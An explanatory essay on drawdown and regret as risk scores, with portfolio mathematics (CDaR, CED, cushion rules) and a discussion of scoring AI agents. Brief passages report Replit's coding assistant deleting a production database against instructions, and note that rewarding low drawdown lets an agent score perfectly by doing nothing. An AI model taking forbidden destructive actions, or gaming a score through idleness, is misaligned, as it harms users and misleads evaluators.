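# Drawdown as a score for an AI agent's worst missed opportunity, and where the portfolio analogy fails

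## What drawdown measures, and how it differs from a missed opportunity

Drawdown is the amount by which an investment has fallen below its highest value so far. Chekhlov, Uryasev and Zabarankin (2003), in *Portfolio Optimization with Drawdown Constraints*, give the example of a portfolio that once reached $10 million and now stands at $9 million, a drawdown of $1 million, or 10%. Fund managers have long used the largest such fall as a measure of risk. Some people who evaluate AI agents, programs that carry out a task by choosing one action after another, now use it too, as in *LiveMACE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents trade. Ordinary drawdown does not measure the worst opportunity an agent missed, and most of the difficulty in scoring that is finding a measure that does.

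### Definitions

Write $V_t$ for the value of an account at time $t$. The record of these values at successive times is the value path. The running maximum $M_t$ is the highest point the path has reached by time $t$, and the drawdown $D_t$ is the gap between that point and the current value:

$$M_t = \max_{0 \le s \le t} V_s, \qquad D_t = M_t - V_t .$$

Dividing $D_t$ by $M_t$ turns it into a percentage. Drawdown is never negative, and it is zero whenever the account is at its highest value so far. An account that goes 100, 120, 90, 110 has running maxima of 100, 120, 120, 120, so its drawdowns are 0, 0, 30, 10. The maximum drawdown is 30 and the average drawdown is 10, even though the account ended above where it started. Because drawdown measures the fall from a peak, an account can have a large one without ever losing any of the original stake.

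Maximum drawdown also depends on the order of gains and losses. Suppose an account starts at 100, gains 10 twice and loses 5 twice. If gains and losses alternate, the account goes to 110, 105, 115 and 110, and its maximum drawdown is 5. If both gains come first, it goes to 110, 120, 115 and 110, and its maximum drawdown is 10, although the final value and the average change are the same.

Drawdown can be measured on an agent's rewards as well as on money. A reward is the number that a task's designer assigns to what an agent has just done, and the running total of an agent's rewards is a value path. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed so far, and a rollout is one complete run of an agent on a task.

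### Why fund managers watch it

Drawdown owes much of its standing to managed futures and hedge funds. In managed futures, a commodity trading advisor trades futures contracts (agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date) with clients' money and depends on their fees. According to Chekhlov and colleagues, clients rarely stay with an advisor after more than two years in drawdown, even a small one, and clients of a low- or average-risk advisor are unlikely to sit through a fall of 50%. Traders who run a bank's own money face tighter limits. The bank typically reviews them at a drawdown of around 15% and may shut them down at around 20%, even if the strategy might have recovered later.

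Goldberg and Mahmoud (2014) point out in *On a Convex Measure of Drawdown Risk* that after an abrupt fall, an investor who trades with borrowed money may be unable to get funding, have to sell at the bottom, and miss the recovery. Risk measures based only on the end of the intended holding period then describe a date when the investor no longer holds the investment. The running maximum also affects managers' pay. Drechsler describes the usual hedge fund contract as paying the manager a share of returns above the fund's historical maximum, the "high-water mark", so a manager whose fund is in drawdown earns no performance fee until the fund returns to that level.

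US regulators wrote the measure into law in the 1990s. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, proposed that advisors disclose their worst falls, but commenters pointed out that the draft never defined "draw-down". The CFTC's *Amendments to Commodity Pool Operator and Commodity Trading Advisor Disclosure Rules* (1995) added a definition. The current text, in the eCFR's *§ 4.10 Definitions*, defines the worst peak-to-valley draw-down as the "greatest cumulative percentage decline in month-end net asset value" before the fund regains its earlier level. Under the eCFR's *§ 4.35 Performance disclosures*, an advisor must report that figure for the last five calendar years and the current year to date, beneath a warning that past performance does not necessarily indicate future results.

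*Drawdowns* (Van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues, 2020) notes that asset managers routinely use drawdown to decide where to put money and when to withdraw it, while academics rarely calculate it, perhaps because it depends on the path of returns and is harder to estimate precisely. *Maximum Drawdown as Predictor of Mutual Fund Performance and Flows* (Yan and Riley, 2022) found that investors put less money into mutual funds with larger maximum drawdowns, even after controlling for the usual measures of past performance. They seem to have some reason to, because among funds with relatively strong records, those with low past drawdowns went on to earn an average of 2.40% a year more than their risk exposures would explain.

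### Why a worst-case score appeals to people who test agents

The standard score for an AI agent is its average success rate over a set of tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that this score counts a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of a user's files. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. They also tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

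An average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose one agent earns 9 points in each of 100 rollouts, while another earns 10 points in 99 of them and loses 90 in the remaining one. Both average 9. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean outcome within a chosen worst share, distinguishes them. Over the worst 5% of rollouts, the first agent averages 9 and the second averages −10. Drawdown also distinguishes them if the rollouts follow one another and the points accumulate, because the first agent's total never falls and the second's drops by 90.

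Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. Averaging it in, they argue, would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. But separating safety does not help much if the safety score then averages the dangerous cases with all the safe ones, as theirs in effect does. It multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity and subtracts the result from one. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1.0) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a violation of the lowest severity (0.25) in 4% of them. A separate harm score, calculated only from the tasks that went wrong, distinguishes the two.

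Averages can also mislead when an agent has to succeed repeatedly. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents that retrieve information, gives a 2.2% chance of eight successes in a row for an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. That is the chance that eight trials drawn without replacement from those ten are all successes. If the agent's true success rate were 80% and its runs were independent, the chance would be about 17%. Both figures are far below what "80% reliable" suggests to most people.

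These are good reasons to want some worst-case score, but weaker reasons to want drawdown in particular. A fund manager cares about the fall from the peak because clients remember the peak and leave, or because lenders force a sale. Whether anything comparable happens to an agent depends on the task.

### The idle account

Suppose an investor holds 100 in cash while an index rises from 100 to 200. The account never falls below its own highest value, so its drawdown is zero throughout. The investor could have had 200 by buying the index, so the missed opportunity is 100, but no drawdown statistic computed from the account's own record will show it.

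The "could have had" needs a name. A baseline is whatever one compares a record with: another policy, an asset, or a past value. If $B_t$ is the value the baseline would have reached by time $t$ from the same start, then regret is

$$R_t = B_t - V_t .$$

A missed opportunity is regret against the best option that was open to the agent. Drawdown looks back at what one had, whereas regret looks across at what one could have had. The two can come apart in either direction:

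| Case | Account | Index | Final drawdown | Final regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash throughout | stays at 100 | 100, then 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Holds the index through a fall | 100, 200, 150 | 100, 200, 150 | 50 | 0 |
| Beats the index, then slips | 100, 200, 150 | 100, 110, 120 | 50 | −30 |

Someone who ranked these accounts by drawdown would put the idle one first. By regret it comes last.

Ordinary drawdown and drawdown relative to a benchmark also differ in real portfolios. *Performance Drawdowns in Asset Management* (Houben, 2018) summarises a study that computed both. The two measures had a low correlation in the study's sample and led to different conclusions. The examples concern one global, actively managed portfolio, so the size of the difference may not generalise, but nothing in the table suggests that the two measures would agree anywhere.

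Drawdown is still related to missed opportunity, because it measures regret against one unusual baseline, having sold everything at the peak and held the cash ever since. Shepp and Shiryaev (1993), in *The Russian Option*, designed a contract around this regret. It pays its holder the highest price reached since the purchase, discounted for time, so the holder has little or no reason to wish they had exercised it earlier. *Minimax perfect stopping rules for selling an asset near its ultimate maximum* (2016) distinguishes regret over the past, about a better price that has passed, from regret over the future, about a better price still to come. The seller can know the first on the day of the sale, but the full regret stays unknown until the end of the period. Drawdown includes only regret over the past, so anyone can compute it from a single record at any moment, but it leaves out regret over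 the future.

### What regret needs that drawdown does not

The idea of regret comes from decision theory. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) traces it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed comparing an action's payoff with that of the best action in the same circumstances. The name seems to have come from John Milnor that year. Savage disliked it, partly because it was "charged with emotion" and partly because it suggested that one always finds out what one lost. The second objection matters for AI agents because an agent that took one approach to a problem usually has no record of how the other would have gone, whereas the owner of the idle account can look up the index in a newspaper.

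In the modern theory, a learner makes a choice in each of many rounds, and its regret is the total payoff of some comparator minus its own. (Orabona uses losses instead of payoffs, which reverses the signs.) The comparator is usually the single option that, in hindsight, would have given the highest total payoff if chosen in every round. A learner is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero or below as the rounds go on.

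The measured size of a missed opportunity depends heavily on which options count as open. Suppose the index in the example went 100, 150, 120, 200. An account that bought at the start and held would have ended at 200, while one that also sold at 150 and bought back in at 120 would have ended at 250. The idle account's missed opportunity is therefore 100 by the first standard and 150 by the second, though meeting the second would have required foresight nobody had. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), which applies regret to agents that run on language models, sets out both standards. Its "dynamic regret" compares the agent with the best decision in every round, and is never smaller than regret against a fixed decision.

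*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) states another assumption of the classical model, that an action affects only the current round's payoff. This is nearly true for a small investor in a large index, since the index would have risen whether or not the investor held it. But an agent that rewrites part of a program changes what every later step has to work with. Its baseline would have faced different situations, so the agent's own record doesn't show how the baseline would have scored.

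### Choices for anyone designing such a score

Measuring drawdown first requires deciding what value to record and how often. Under the federal definition, which uses month-end values, a fund that falls 30% and recovers between two month-ends has no drawdown. In *LiveMACE*, the agents make decisions every four hours, but the main measures use hourly returns because prices move between decisions. For an agent with no account, someone has to choose a number to represent its worth partway through a task, and sometimes there may be no sensible choice.

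The score also depends on what the agent is compared with. The agent's own peak can be read from its record, but comparing against it leaves out missed opportunities, as the idle account shows. Comparing against a fixed alternative requires knowing or estimating how that alternative would have done, and comparing against the best of many alternatives requires this for all of them.

The shortfalls also have to be combined into one number. The maximum depends on a single event, while the average dilutes that event with all the days that had little or no shortfall. Conditional drawdown averages a chosen fraction of the drawdowns in a record, starting from the worst, so its value lies between the two. With many rollouts, an evaluator also has to choose whether to average each rollout's worst shortfall or look only at the worst rollouts.

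Reporting an agent's drawdown and training on it are separate decisions. A developer who uses drawdown only to inspect a finished agent can see that an idle agent has done nothing and discount its perfect score. A training process that rewards only low drawdown has no such check, and the easiest way for an agent to get a perfect score is to do nothing.

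## How to compute maximum, average and tail drawdown

An account that goes 100, 120, 90, 110, 150, 105 falls twice, once from 120 and once from 150. To find its drawdowns, carry the highest value so far along the record and subtract the current value from it:

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value path | 100 | 120 | 90 | 110 | 150 | 105 |
| Running maximum | 100 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 150 | 150 |
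| Drawdown | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 45 |
| As a percentage | 0% | 0% | 25% | 8.3% | 0% | 30% |

The maximum drawdown is 45, or 30%. The six drawdowns add up to 85, so the average drawdown is about 14.2. The two largest drawdowns, 45 and 30, make up the worst third of the record and average 37.5.

Leaving values out of the record can lower the maximum drawdown but never raise it. Recording only the first, third and fifth values would give the path 100, 90, 150, with a maximum drawdown of 10. An evaluator who records one agent after every step and another after every tenth step therefore gives the second an advantage.

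### Units or percentages

The last fall in this record is the worse one in both units and percentages. If the account had ended at 115 instead of 105, the last fall would still be larger in units (35 against 30) but smaller as a percentage of its peak (23% against 25%). *On Inefficiency of Markowitz-Style Investment Strategies When Drawdown is Important* (2017) has a starker example, in which a hypothetical account drops early from 3 to 0.5, a fall of 83%, but has its largest fall in units, 4.5, much later.

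Measuring drawdown in percentages makes sense when bets grow with the account. Units suit the futures trading system that Chekhlov and colleagues studied, which always based its risk on the original $20 million, regardless of later gains or losses. An agent's running score is often more like the futures system, because a given step of a task is usually worth the same number of points however many the agent already has.

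Percentage drawdown can also exceed 100% or be undefined when it is computed on a running score. The definition in *On Control of Drawdown* (2026) requires a positive starting value, and the percentage stays at or below 100 only if the account never goes below zero. A running total of rewards normally starts at zero and may well go negative. An agent that earns 1 point and then loses 10 is 1,000% below its peak, and one that only loses points has no percentage drawdown because its peak is zero. The rest of this section gives drawdowns in units unless it states a percentage.

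### From the average to the maximum

Chekhlov and colleagues defined a family of measures that runs from the average drawdown to the maximum. They call it conditional drawdown-at-risk, or CDaR. Let $D_1, \dots, D_N$ be the drawdowns in a record and let $1-\alpha$ be the worst share that one wants to average, so that $\alpha = 0.95$ means the worst 5%. For a record with equally spaced times, the conditional drawdown is

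$$\Delta_\alpha = \min_{\zeta} \left\{ \zeta + \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \max(D_k - \zeta,\, 0) \right\}.$$

When $(1-\alpha)N$ is a whole number, this is the mean of that many of the largest drawdowns. Otherwise the formula counts only part of the borderline drawdown. The worst quarter of the six-point record is one and a half drawdowns, so it includes all of the 45 and half of the 30, which gives $(45 + 15)/1.5 = 40$. The minimum over $\zeta$ gives the same answer. Setting $\zeta = 30$ gives $30 + 15/1.5 = 40$, while setting it to 20 or 40 gives about 43.3. The best $\zeta$ is the threshold where the chosen tail begins. Averaging the largest drawdowns directly is easier by hand for a single record, but the minimization requires no sorting, so a linear program can use it to choose a portfolio.

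At $\alpha = 0$ the tail is the whole record, so the conditional drawdown is the average, 14.2. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the tail shrinks to a single recorded value and the conditional drawdown becomes the maximum, 45. The "worst 5%" of a six-point record is therefore its maximum, and a 5% tail can differ from the maximum only when the record has more than 20 values. A fund's record is long enough. IAQF's *Drawdown Part 1*, a set of slides from the International Association for Quantitative Finance, describes a case with 3,180 working days, where the worst 5% is 159 daily drawdowns. But an agent may finish a task in a dozen steps, and then its 5% tail drawdown is the same as its maximum.

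Three more accounts illustrate how much each measure leaves out:

| Value path | Maximum | Mean of worst third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 70, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| 100, 70, 70, 70, 70, 100 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 100, 94, 94, 94, 94, 94 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The first two accounts have the same maximum drawdown, although the second spends four times as long at the bottom. The first and third have the same average drawdown, although the first fell by 30 and the third by 6. The mean of the worst third is different for all three accounts. But the third account is best or joint best on all three measures, and it is the only one that ended with a loss.

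Chekhlov and colleagues preferred to use the worst 5% or 10% of drawdowns rather than the maximum or the overall average, because this tail includes many serious drawdowns without letting the small ones dominate. They based this preference on one set of historical records and did not investigate how well their portfolios would do afterwards. For an agent, the better measure probably depends on the harm. The maximum is more suitable if a brief failure does as much damage as a long one, as when an agent deletes a database, whereas the average suits damage that accumulates for as long as the agent stays below its peak.

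### Many paths

An evaluator can often run an agent on the same task many times, whereas a fund has only one history. There are two natural ways to combine the rollouts. The first, from *Drawdown measure in portfolio optimization* (Chekhlov et al., 2005), extends conditional drawdown to many paths. It pools the drawdowns from all times in all paths, weights them by the paths' probabilities, and averages the worst share of the pool. The formula is the one above, with the sum running over every path as well as every time.

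Goldberg and Mahmoud (2016), in *Drawdown*, instead keep only the maximum drawdown of each path and average the worst share of those maxima. They call the result conditional expected drawdown, or CED. Let $\mu$ be the maximum drawdown of a randomly drawn path, and let $\mathrm{DT}_\alpha$ be the threshold that $\mu$ exceeds with probability $1-\alpha$. If $\mu$ has a continuous distribution, then

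$$\mathrm{CED}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mu \mid \mu > \mathrm{DT}_\alpha\right].$$

With a finite number of equally likely rollouts, one lists their maximum drawdowns and averages the largest few.

Suppose an agent completes four rollouts of six recorded values each. The first goes 100, 70, 100, 100, 100, 100, the second goes 100, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80, and the other two never fall. The pool contains 24 drawdowns, and its worst quarter consists of one 30 and five 20s, so the conditional drawdown is about 21.7. The worst quarter of the rollouts is just the first rollout, so the CED is that rollout's maximum drawdown, 30. If the first rollout had dropped to 70 and stayed there, the conditional drawdown would be about 28.3 and the CED would still be 30.

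Unlike CED, conditional drawdown therefore reflects how long falls last. Duration can matter a good deal, and *The Temporal Dimension of Risk* (2015) analyses it as a separate kind of risk. But pooling makes it harder to measure how badly a bad run goes, because one rollout can supply most of the tail. In the altered example, one rollout supplies five of the six tail values, and a rollout with twice as many steps would put twice as many values into the pool. CED counts each rollout once, but the rollouts should still be about equally long, since a longer one has more chances to fall.

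CED can also be hard to estimate. *Minimum Drawdown Portfolios* (Papanicolaou, Goldberg and Mahmoud, 2018) explains that this is because a 95% level uses only 5% of the simulations. An evaluator with 100 rollouts would be averaging five numbers. Fund managers are usually worse off because they must build their paths from a single history. Goldberg and Mahmoud, for example, used six-month stretches of the S&P 500 index between 1950 and 2013.

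Averaging a tail does not necessarily give a less noisy estimate than taking a single maximum. In *Portfolio Management with Drawdown-Based Measures*, Molyboga and L'Ahelec (2016) ran 1,000 simulations with five hypothetical investments, each with a 36-month record. The standard deviation of the errors was 17.39% for CED, the tail average, and 17.07% for the historical maximum drawdown. A modified CED, which first subtracts each investment's average return, reduced it to 12.2%. Subtracting the average may be worthwhile for someone choosing among funds whose past average returns are unreliable, but in scoring agents it would remove much of the difference between an agent that usually gains points and one that usually loses them.

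### Changing the scale and mixing accounts

When computed in units, these measures are never negative, and adding the same constant to every value doesn't change them, so an agent gains nothing from starting with 50 free points. Multiplying every value by a positive number multiplies each measure by that number. A task marked out of 1,000 therefore produces ten times the drawdown of the same task marked out of 100. An evaluator who averages drawdowns over several tasks has to choose a common scale first, and that choice can determine which tasks affect the average most.

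The measures are also convex, which means that the drawdown of a mixture of two accounts is never larger than the weighted average of their separate drawdowns. Convexity expresses mathematically the advice that investors should diversify. Suppose one account goes 100, 120, 90 and another goes 100, 80, 110. Their maximum drawdowns are 30 and 20. An investor who puts half the money in each has 100, 100, 100 and no drawdown, because the peak of the mixture is never higher than the weighted average of the two peaks, and it is lower when the accounts peak at different times.

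Agents can't always be mixed like this. An evaluator who tosses a coin to decide which of two agents to run gets a maximum drawdown of 30 or 20, and 25 on average, with no benefit from their different timing. Convexity helps only when the agents' scores are added within the same run, as when several agents work on separate parts of a project and the project's score is their sum. The evaluator can then also calculate how much each agent contributed to the drawdown. Goldberg and Mahmoud assign each holding in a portfolio the amount it lost between the peak and the trough of the whole portfolio's worst fall, averaged over the bad paths. The same calculation would work for a team of agents with a shared score.

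### The order of gains and losses

The previous section's example of two gains and two losses showed that rearranging the same changes can double the maximum drawdown. The effect can be much larger over a long record. *Alternative Risk Measures*, part of an online textbook on portfolios, rearranges the S&P 500's returns over a period when the index's actual maximum drawdown was 34%. The best order gives a maximum drawdown of about 12.5%, and the worst gives nearly 100%. The average return and the volatility (the standard deviation of returns) are the same in every order.

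This is a reason to use drawdown if the order means something. Losses often come in runs, and a run of small losses can ruin an account as thoroughly as a crash. Statisticians call the tendency of one period's return to resemble the last one's serial correlation. Goldberg and Mahmoud model it with the equation

$$r_t = \kappa\, r_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the return at time $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise, and a positive $\kappa$ means that a loss is more likely than usual to follow a loss. When they simulated returns with larger and larger values of $\kappa$, volatility, CVaR and CED all rose, but CED rose by far the fastest.

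They then estimated $\kappa$ over rolling six-month windows of daily returns on US equities and US government bonds from 1982 to 2013, and calculated how closely it moved with each measure:

| Correlation with $\kappa$ | Volatility | CVaR (worst 10%) | CED (worst 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US equities | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| US government bonds | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.69 |

Because the windows overlap, these figures rest on far fewer independent observations than there are days. The simulation is cleaner evidence because only $\kappa$ changes. The arithmetic also supports the conclusion. Volatility and CVaR here describe single days, while drawdown depends on totals over many days. Over a long period, serial correlation multiplies the spread of the total return by about $\sqrt{(1+\kappa)/(1-\kappa)}$, compared with uncorrelated returns of the same daily volatility. For $\kappa = 0.5$ the factor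 is about 1.7, which daily volatility and CVaR would not show.

The choice of measure can change how much each holding appears to contribute to risk. In a portfolio of 60% equities and 40% bonds, equities accounted for more than 90% of the volatility and of the CVaR, but only about 75% of the CED. Goldberg and Mahmoud suspected that bonds contributed more to drawdown than to the other two measures because bonds occasionally have long runs of losses. They reproduced the difference in a simulated portfolio with serially correlated returns, and it disappeared when they removed the serial correlation.

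An agent's errors are likely to come in runs. If it misreads its instructions at step 3, it may get steps 4 to 20 wrong as a result. If each error subtracts a point and each success adds one, the agent's average score per step is the same as if those errors had been scattered among its successes, but its maximum drawdown is much larger. This difference could help an evaluator find agents that don't notice their mistakes. But if the evaluator has combined unrelated tasks in an arbitrary order, the drawdown partly depends on that order.

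### A better path can have a larger drawdown

Suppose one account goes from 100 to 200 to 150, while another stays at 100 throughout. The first is never worth less than the second and is worth more at two of the three times. Yet its maximum drawdown is 50 and its average drawdown is about 16.7, while the second account scores zero on both. The tail measures also rate the first account as riskier. Drawdown therefore violates what economists call monotonicity, or respect for dominance, which requires that a path at least as high as another at every moment not count as riskier.

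Combining drawdown with a measure of performance does not generally solve this. The Calmar ratio, a common example, divides an investment's return by its maximum drawdown. *Acceptability Indices of Performance for Bounded Càdlàg Processes* (2019) shows that the ratio fails the usual requirements for a performance index because maximum drawdown is not monotone. For example, the path 100, 150, 130, 150 is never below the path 100, 110, 109, 110, but has a lower ratio. The first path gains 50 with a drawdown of 20, a ratio of 2.5, while the second gains 10 with a drawdown of 1, a ratio of 10.

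Subtracting the drawdown causes the same problem. Suppose a score is the final value minus half the maximum drawdown. The path 100, 300, 150 scores 75, while an account that stays at 100 scores 100, even though the first path ends higher. With a smaller penalty, the better path still scores lower if its peak is high enough.

Goldberg and Mahmoud prove that CED is not monotone, but they think this matters little in practice. Monotonicity comes from work on how much capital a regulator should require a bank to hold, where a position with larger losses clearly needs more. They designed CED for managing portfolios and place it in the same family as the standard deviation, which also penalises a profitable but uneven account more than an idle one, and which few people would use alone to pick an investment.

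The peak itself also matters. A client who joined the fund at 200 has lost 50, even though the earliest client is still ahead. Even the earliest client could have done better by selling at the peak. *A nonlinear optimisation model for constructing minimal drawdown portfolios* (2019) gives an example of a portfolio that peaks at 90 and later stands at 60. Its owner could have sold at the peak, bought the same assets back for 60, and kept 30 in cash.

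This defence works only where someone could have kept the peak. Otherwise, the failure of dominance is a defect in the score, because an agent is penalised for having temporarily done better than its rival. A coding agent that gets 200 tests to pass and then breaks 50 of them has wasted progress if it could have saved the earlier version of the program. A chess program that gives up its queen and forces checkmate three moves later has a drawdown of nine points on the usual count of pieces, but it could not have won the game just by keeping those points.

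## How a portfolio is managed under a drawdown limit

An investor can try to keep drawdown under a limit in two ways. The first is to choose the fixed weights that would have earned the most on past or simulated returns without breaking the limit. The second is to adjust the amount at risk as the account rises and falls, cutting it as the limit gets close. Fixed weights are only sure to stay within the limit on the returns used to choose them, while adjusting the amount at risk can work on any future path, but only under strict assumptions.

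### Fixed weights and the linear program

The two accounts in the previous section went 100, 120, 90 and 100, 80, 110. An investor who puts a share $x$ in the first account and the rest in the second has $80 + 40x$ at the second time and $110 - 20x$ at the third. Putting everything in the second account gives the highest final value, 110, but with a maximum drawdown of 20. If the limit is 8, the value must not drop below 92, so $x$ must be at least 0.3. The best choice is 0.3, which gives the path 100, 92, 104. The limit reduces the investor's gain from 10 to 4.

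With dozens of investments and thousands of days, this becomes awkward because changing the weights can move the peak to a different date. Chekhlov and colleagues get round this by treating the running maximum at each time as an extra unknown. Let $x$ be the list of weights and $y_k$ the list of each investment's total return up to time $k$, without compounding, so that the portfolio's total return is $y_k \cdot x$. To earn as much as possible while the mean of the worst $1-\alpha$ of the drawdowns stays within a limit $L$, one solves

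$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x,\,u,\,z,\,\zeta}\quad & y_N \cdot x \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \zeta + \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} z_k \le L, \\
& z_k \ge u_k - y_k \cdot x - \zeta, \quad z_k \ge 0, \\
& u_k \ge y_k \cdot x, \quad u_k \ge u_{k-1}, \quad u_0 = 0,
\end{aligned}
$$

together with upper and lower bounds on the weights.

The last line makes $u_k$ at least as large as every value the portfolio has reached so far, including its starting value of zero. $u_k$ can exceed the running maximum, but that would only increase the calculated drawdowns and make the limit harder to meet, so it never improves the solution. In the same way, $z_k$ stands for the amount by which a drawdown exceeds the threshold $\zeta$ from the formula for conditional drawdown, or zero if it doesn't. The solver finds $\zeta$ along with the weights. To limit the maximum drawdown instead, one drops $z$ and $\zeta$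 and requires $u_k - y_k \cdot x \le L$ at every time.

Every line is now a sum of unknowns multiplied by known constants, which makes the problem a linear program. Standard software solves very large linear programs quickly and finds the best possible answer. With 32 investments and 3,180 days, there are 6,393 unknowns, which is not many. A percentage limit works too. *Drawdown Portfolios*, part of an online textbook, explains that a 20% limit requires the value to stay at or above 80% of its running maximum, which is also a linear constraint.

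### The futures study

Chekhlov and colleagues tried this on the records of a trading system in 32 futures markets, covering currencies, government bonds, share indices and metals, from January 1988 to September 1999. Each weight had to lie between 0.2 and 0.8. They needed some upper bound because futures require little money up front, and without one the program could raise both return and drawdown indefinitely by taking larger positions. The table gives average yearly returns, with returns and drawdowns both as percentages of the original $20 million:

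| What the limit applies to | Tightest limit tested | Limit with the best ratio of return to drawdown | Loosest limit tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum drawdown | 4.0%, return 25.0% | 6.0%, return 44.5% | 17.0%, return 83.0% |
| Mean of worst 5% | 3.0%, return 24.2% | 5.0%, return 46.3% | 12.0%, return 83.0% |
| Average drawdown | 0.77%, return 21.7% | 1.23%, return 45.3% | 3.07%, return 83.0% |

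At the loosest limits the three portfolios are practically the same, because nearly every weight has reached 0.8. They differ between the extremes. At the best ratio, for example, the weight on the Japanese yen is 0.34 with a limit on the maximum drawdown and 0.75 with a limit on the worst 5% of drawdowns.

The weights also change more erratically under a limit on the maximum drawdown. One market, labelled FXUSSK (presumably the dollar against the Swedish krona), gets a weight of 0.80 when the limit is 6%, 0.20 when it is 12%, and 0.80 again when it is 15%. With a limit on the worst 5% of drawdowns, its weight rises from 0.20 to about 0.80 as the limit loosens, then stays there. This is only one of the 32 markets, but a limit on the maximum could easily have this effect, because a weight that helps in one fall may be useless once a different fall becomes the largest.

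The program picked the weights using the same 12 years of data on which it then scored them, so the returns are not a forecast. A fairer test picks weights on one period and scores them on the next. *Drawdown Portfolios* reports such a test, using 200 random selections of 50 stocks from the S&P 500 between 2015 and 2020. New weights were chosen each month from the previous year's returns. Portfolios that minimised maximum, average or tail drawdown did not seem to do better than the portfolio with the lowest variance, a much simpler choice. According to the textbook, a firm conclusion would need more experiments. The result is not surprising, because a year has only about 250 trading days, and the worst 5% of them is about a dozen.

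Simulated paths are one way to get more data. IAQF describes building them by bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing returns at random from the historical record to make new histories. The same program then processes all the paths at once, with a separate running maximum for each. This gives more drawdowns to average but no new information about markets. If the simulation draws single days independently, it also breaks up the runs of losses that make drawdown different from volatility.

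### Holding a multiple of the cushion

Another weakness of fixed weights is that the procedure has no rule for selling if the next fall is worse than any in the record.

Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, worked out what an investor should do who can keep adjusting. Their investor never wants to lose more than a fixed percentage $d$ of the highest wealth reached so far. This sets a floor of $(1-d)M_t$ under the account, and the cushion is the amount by which the account exceeds it:

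$$C_t = V_t - (1-d)M_t .$$

If an investor's willingness to risk a given share of their wealth doesn't depend on how rich they are, their best policy is to keep a constant multiple of the cushion in risky assets and the rest of their wealth in a safe one.

An older method called portfolio insurance has the same form, but its floor doesn't depend on how the account performs. Tying the floor to the peak matters mainly when the account is at a new high. Suppose the account is at its peak of 120 and the limit is 20%, so the floor is 96 and the cushion is 24. If the account gains 10, the floor rises to 104 and the cushion grows by only 2, but if it loses 10, the floor stays at 96 and the cushion shrinks by the full 10. Grossman and Zhou find that an investor at a peak should therefore expect to hold less in risky assets soon afterwards, while an investor close to the floor should expect to hold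 more.

The rule depends on trading continuously. An investor who can sell at every instant of a fall will never cross the floor, however large the multiple, but one who trades once a day can. With a cushion of 14 and a multiple of 6, the risky holding is 84, so an overnight fall of 20% loses 16.8, more than the cushion. Klass and Nowicki (2005) showed in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* that the rule also no longer gives the fastest long-run growth when trades happen at separate times.

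### The exact condition for separate trading times

Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Drawdown-Modulated Feedback Control in Stock Trading*, found the condition that replaces it for an investor who knows the largest possible gain and loss in one step. Hsieh's later paper, *On Control of Drawdown*, extends the condition to trading costs and to any known set of joint returns on several assets. Let $\ell(u)$ be the most that a set of holdings $u$ could lose in the next step, including the cost of trading. The account is then certain to stay within the limit after that step if and only if

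$$\ell(u) \le C .$$

The worst one-step loss, in other words, has to fit inside the cushion.

Suppose the peak is 120, the current value is 110 and the limit is 20%. The floor is then 96 and the cushion is 14. If an asset can lose at most 20% in one step, the investor may hold at most $14/0.2 = 70$ of it and must keep the other 40 in cash. For an investor who sells borrowed shares to bet on a fall, the limit depends on the largest possible rise instead. If that is 25%, the bet may be at most $14/0.25 = 56$.

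If the account doesn't pass its old peak, the floor stays at 96, so the limit holds as long as the new value is at least 96. If the account does pass its old peak, its drawdown is zero. So only the worst possible loss needs checking. If that loss is larger than the cushion, at least one possible return would break the limit. The proof requires knowing which returns can occur, but not how probable they are or whether they are independent from one step to the next.

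An investor who knows how assets move together can sometimes hold more of them. Suppose two assets can each lose 20%, but they never fall in the same step. The investor in the example could put 55 in each, because the worst loss would be 11. Someone who knew only each asset's own range would have to prepare for both falling at once, and that loss of 22 would exceed the limit.

The condition describes every safe choice. To find the one with the highest expected final value, *On Control of Drawdown* assumes that returns are independent between steps and works backwards from the last step. The calculation is manageable because each step depends only on the number of steps left and the ratio of the current value to the peak. With the same number of steps left, an account at 110 with a peak of 120 should divide its money the same way as one at 1,100 with a peak of 1,200.

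### What happens near the floor

The same asset and the same limit give these maximum holdings as the account falls from its peak of 120:

| Account value | Cushion | Most the investor may hold |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 24 | 120 |
| 110 | 14 | 70 |
| 103 | 7 | 35 |
| 99.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| 96 | 0 | 0 |

An investor whose account is at 110 and who holds the full 70 drops to 103 if the asset falls by 10%. The rule then cuts the holding to 35, so if the asset rises by 10%, the account recovers only to 106.5. Without the cut, it would have recovered to 109.3. Selling after falls and buying after rises loses money whenever the market goes back and forth, and this loss is part of the price of the guarantee.

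At 96 the investor isn't allowed to hold any risky assets, so the account can't recover by investing. With 1% annual interest on the cash, it would take about 22 years to get back to 120. The interest would also allow a little risk, but with daily trading the permitted holding at 96 would be about 0.013.

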